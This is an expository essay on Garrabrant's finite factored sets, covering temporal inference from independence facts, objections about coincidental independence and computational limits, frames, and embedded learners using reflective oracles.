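A causal graph with only *X* and *Y* as nodes can't show this. Any probabilities for two variables fit an arrow from *X* to *Y*, an arrow from *Y* to *X*, or a hidden common cause. The only available test is whether *X* and *Y* are independent, which is symmetric in *X* and *Y*. If we added *V* as a third node, we would draw arrows from *X* and *V* into *Y* under Pearl's rules. But someone has to think of adding *V*, and adding every partition would fill the graph with nodes that are functions of other nodes, which causal graphs handle badly.

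### A hidden factor

Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit, *Z*, which we can think of as the output of a relay that sends *Y* on over another noisy line. *Z* is independent of *X* and of *V* once we know *Y*, but depends on both if we don't. *Y* also doesn't fully determine *Z*. Garrabrant proves that *X* is strictly before *Y*, and *Y* strictly before *Z*, in every model that fits. The independences among *X*, *Y* and *Z* alone would fit a chain of arrows in either direction, so the result again depends on *V*.

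Suppose the second line turns 10% of 0s into 1s and 30% of 1s into 0s. Whether it flips a bit depends on the bit, so "Does the second line flip the bit?" can't be an independent factor. Garrabrant's model instead has a hidden factor with three values: the line is stuck at 0, is stuck at 1, or copies its input. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, respectively, give the right error rates. The model has twelve elements, but the observer sees only eight different strings. For example, if a 1 goes in and a 1 comes out, the observer can't tell whether the line copied it or was stuck at 1.

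### Could the independence be a coincidence?

A different process could produce the same table. Suppose someone chooses *Y* first, setting it to 1 with probability 0.38, and then sets *X* to 1 with probability 12/19 if *Y* is 1 and 3/31 if *Y* is 0. All four probabilities are the same as for the noisy line, so temporal inference would wrongly conclude that *X* came first.

The usual defense is that this process needs finely tuned numbers. If we change 12/19 slightly and leave the rest alone, *X* and *V* are no longer independent. On the noisy line, they are independent for any message and any flip rate. This makes the noisy line a better explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other process.

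In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, a reader gave a more ordinary example. Let *X* be whether a person is taller than the median and *Y* whether the person is older than the median. Each has probability one half, which makes *X* independent of *V* however height and age are related, but it makes no sense to conclude that height comes before age. Garrabrant replied that the method, like Pearl's, is for probabilities in "general position", so one should normally avoid probabilities of exactly one half. A complete set of tests would also reveal the problem, because *Y* is independent of *V* too and, as with two fair coins, no model fits.

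The reader then asked about owning a car on Monday (*X*) and on Tuesday (*Y*). If people without cars get one more often than owners lose theirs, *X* isn't independent of *V*, even though Monday comes first. The inference works only if both changes are equally likely, which looks like a coincidence too. Garrabrant answered that independence shows that *X* is before *Y*, but *X* can be before *Y* without it. He added that "general position" is relative to a given kind of structure. This answer is consistent, but it means that an observer must already assume that a factored set produced the data to decide which independences are coincidences. That assumption is reasonable for a line that flips bits regardless of their value, but less reasonable for car ownership.

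The same reader also questioned what "before" means here. Suppose Bob looks into ten envelopes and then tells Alice what is in three of them. Her knowledge depends on three factors and his on ten, so hers is strictly before his, although she got it from him. When asked what a scientist could conclude from such a relation, Garrabrant said, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He did list reasons to call it time, including that it works well for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. When the factors are the cells' starting states, one cell's state is before another's if it is earlier and close enough to influence it.

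### From independence facts to an algorithm

The database consists of exact facts, but an observer has only samples. If the first line flipped 20% of 0s and 21% of 1s, the observer would need about 31,000 bits for the difference to reach two standard errors. With fewer bits, the observer might well treat *X* and *V* as independent and infer an order that the exact probabilities don't support. The definitions include no measure of how confident the observer should be in an entry.

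In 2021 Garrabrant also left open whether temporal inference is decidable, meaning that some program could always determine whether a time relation follows from a database. Checking every model up to some size would be enough if larger models never showed a new pattern. In the comments, Garrabrant argued that such a size exists for each finite set of worlds, because histories can overlap in only finitely many patterns and each possible pattern has a smallest model. But he listed finding a computable bound on that size as an open problem.

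Without the bound, a search through models can show only that a relation doesn't follow, by finding a counterexample, while a search through proofs like the one above can show only that a relation does. Running both searches would decide every case if every relation that follows had such a proof, but Garrabrant doesn't establish this.

He also asked for a program that could do temporal inference efficiently on small examples, and called the problem "very intractable" by default. Even for the eight strings of three bits, a complete database has about 71 billion triples, because the strings have 4,140 partitions. A set of twelve elements, as in the model with the hidden factor, can be factored in only four ways up to renaming, but there are about 69 billion functions from that set to the eight strings.

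The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues partly addresses cases where someone has raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and wants to find the variables behind it, such as the positions of objects. The paper proves what follows from a factored space model, but its main text contains no algorithm for finding one. It credits Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens with an earlier causal discovery method that uses independence between functions of variables, but that method covers only two binary variables.

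Many factored sets would also leave too little evidence in a database. If *S* is much larger than Ω and the function between them is random, there will probably be only trivial independences. Garrabrant suggests comparing the probabilities directly in such cases. For example, a model with three binary factors has three adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over five worlds has four, so the model can't produce every distribution. Observing a distribution it can't produce would rule it out. This might reveal an order even without any independence, but he didn't develop it into a method.

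### Finding a frame

Frames have no counterpart to temporal inference, because nothing in the theory selects a frame from data. One could try to borrow the method, since a factored set model with two factors is almost a frame. In the simplest model of the noisy line, the factors are the bit sent and whether the line flips it:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{no flip} & \text{flip}\\ \hline \text{send 0} & 00 & 01\\ \text{send 1} & 11 & 10\end{array}$$

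But a frame and its dual give the same model, so the data can't show which factor is the agent. Inferring this frame also requires a sender who has sent both bits many times, independently of the noise. If the sender always sends 0, *X* is certain, and the data contain no information about the second row. Similarly, an agent that always takes the five-dollar bill gets no data about taking the ten.

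### Learners inside the world they learn about

Recent results on embedded learners come from Bayesian prediction and reflective oracles. Wyeth, Hutter and their coauthors use a reflective oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best replies for every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. They also prove that Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly come close to a Nash equilibrium. They find this surprising because some equilibria require players to choose at random, which a Bayesian never has to do.

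If the players don't know the game either, they can use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. These players also come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game. Their strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can approximate them ever more closely but can't determine how close it has come.

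*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this approach to hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent. If the true universe has positive weight, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities even if the future is unlike the past. Standard reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but this assumption fails when the environment contains other learners.

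These guarantees still require the truth to be among the hypotheses. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asks what a predictor can learn when only part of the data follows a rule it can represent. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The copying world, where an ordinary universal predictor can fail, has this form, with actions as the odd bits and observations as the even bits.

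A predictor *ξ* with a reflective oracle does learn the copying pattern. Kusum's argument uses a hypothesis *ν* that predicts a copy at each even position and uses *ξ*'s forecasts at the odd ones. The oracle gives hypotheses access to *ξ*'s forecasts, so *ν* is in *ξ*'s hypothesis class. An ordinary universal predictor's hypotheses can't use its forecasts, because the forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses.

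If *ν* takes *k* bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, *ξ*'s total loss exceeds *ν*'s by at most *k* bits. The two lose the same amount at odd positions, and *ν* loses nothing at even ones, so

$$\sum_{t\ \text{even}}\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x_t\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})}\ \le\ k$$

If *k* is 20, *ξ* gives the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, even if an adversary picks the odd bits. Kusum also covers rules that only limit the probability of the next bit to a range, and proves that *ξ*'s forecasts almost surely approach that range. Wyeth and Hutter had thought their result for the rescaled ordinary predictor was unlikely to extend from deterministic worlds to random ones.

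This is closer to an embedded agent's situation, since such an agent may understand only part of its world. An orthogonality database also only partly describes a process, but the theory of factored sets has no similar bound on an agent's errors as it learns. Kusum's predictor still needs an oracle that no ordinary program can reproduce exactly, so the result doesn't show how an agent with limited computing power could learn in the same way.
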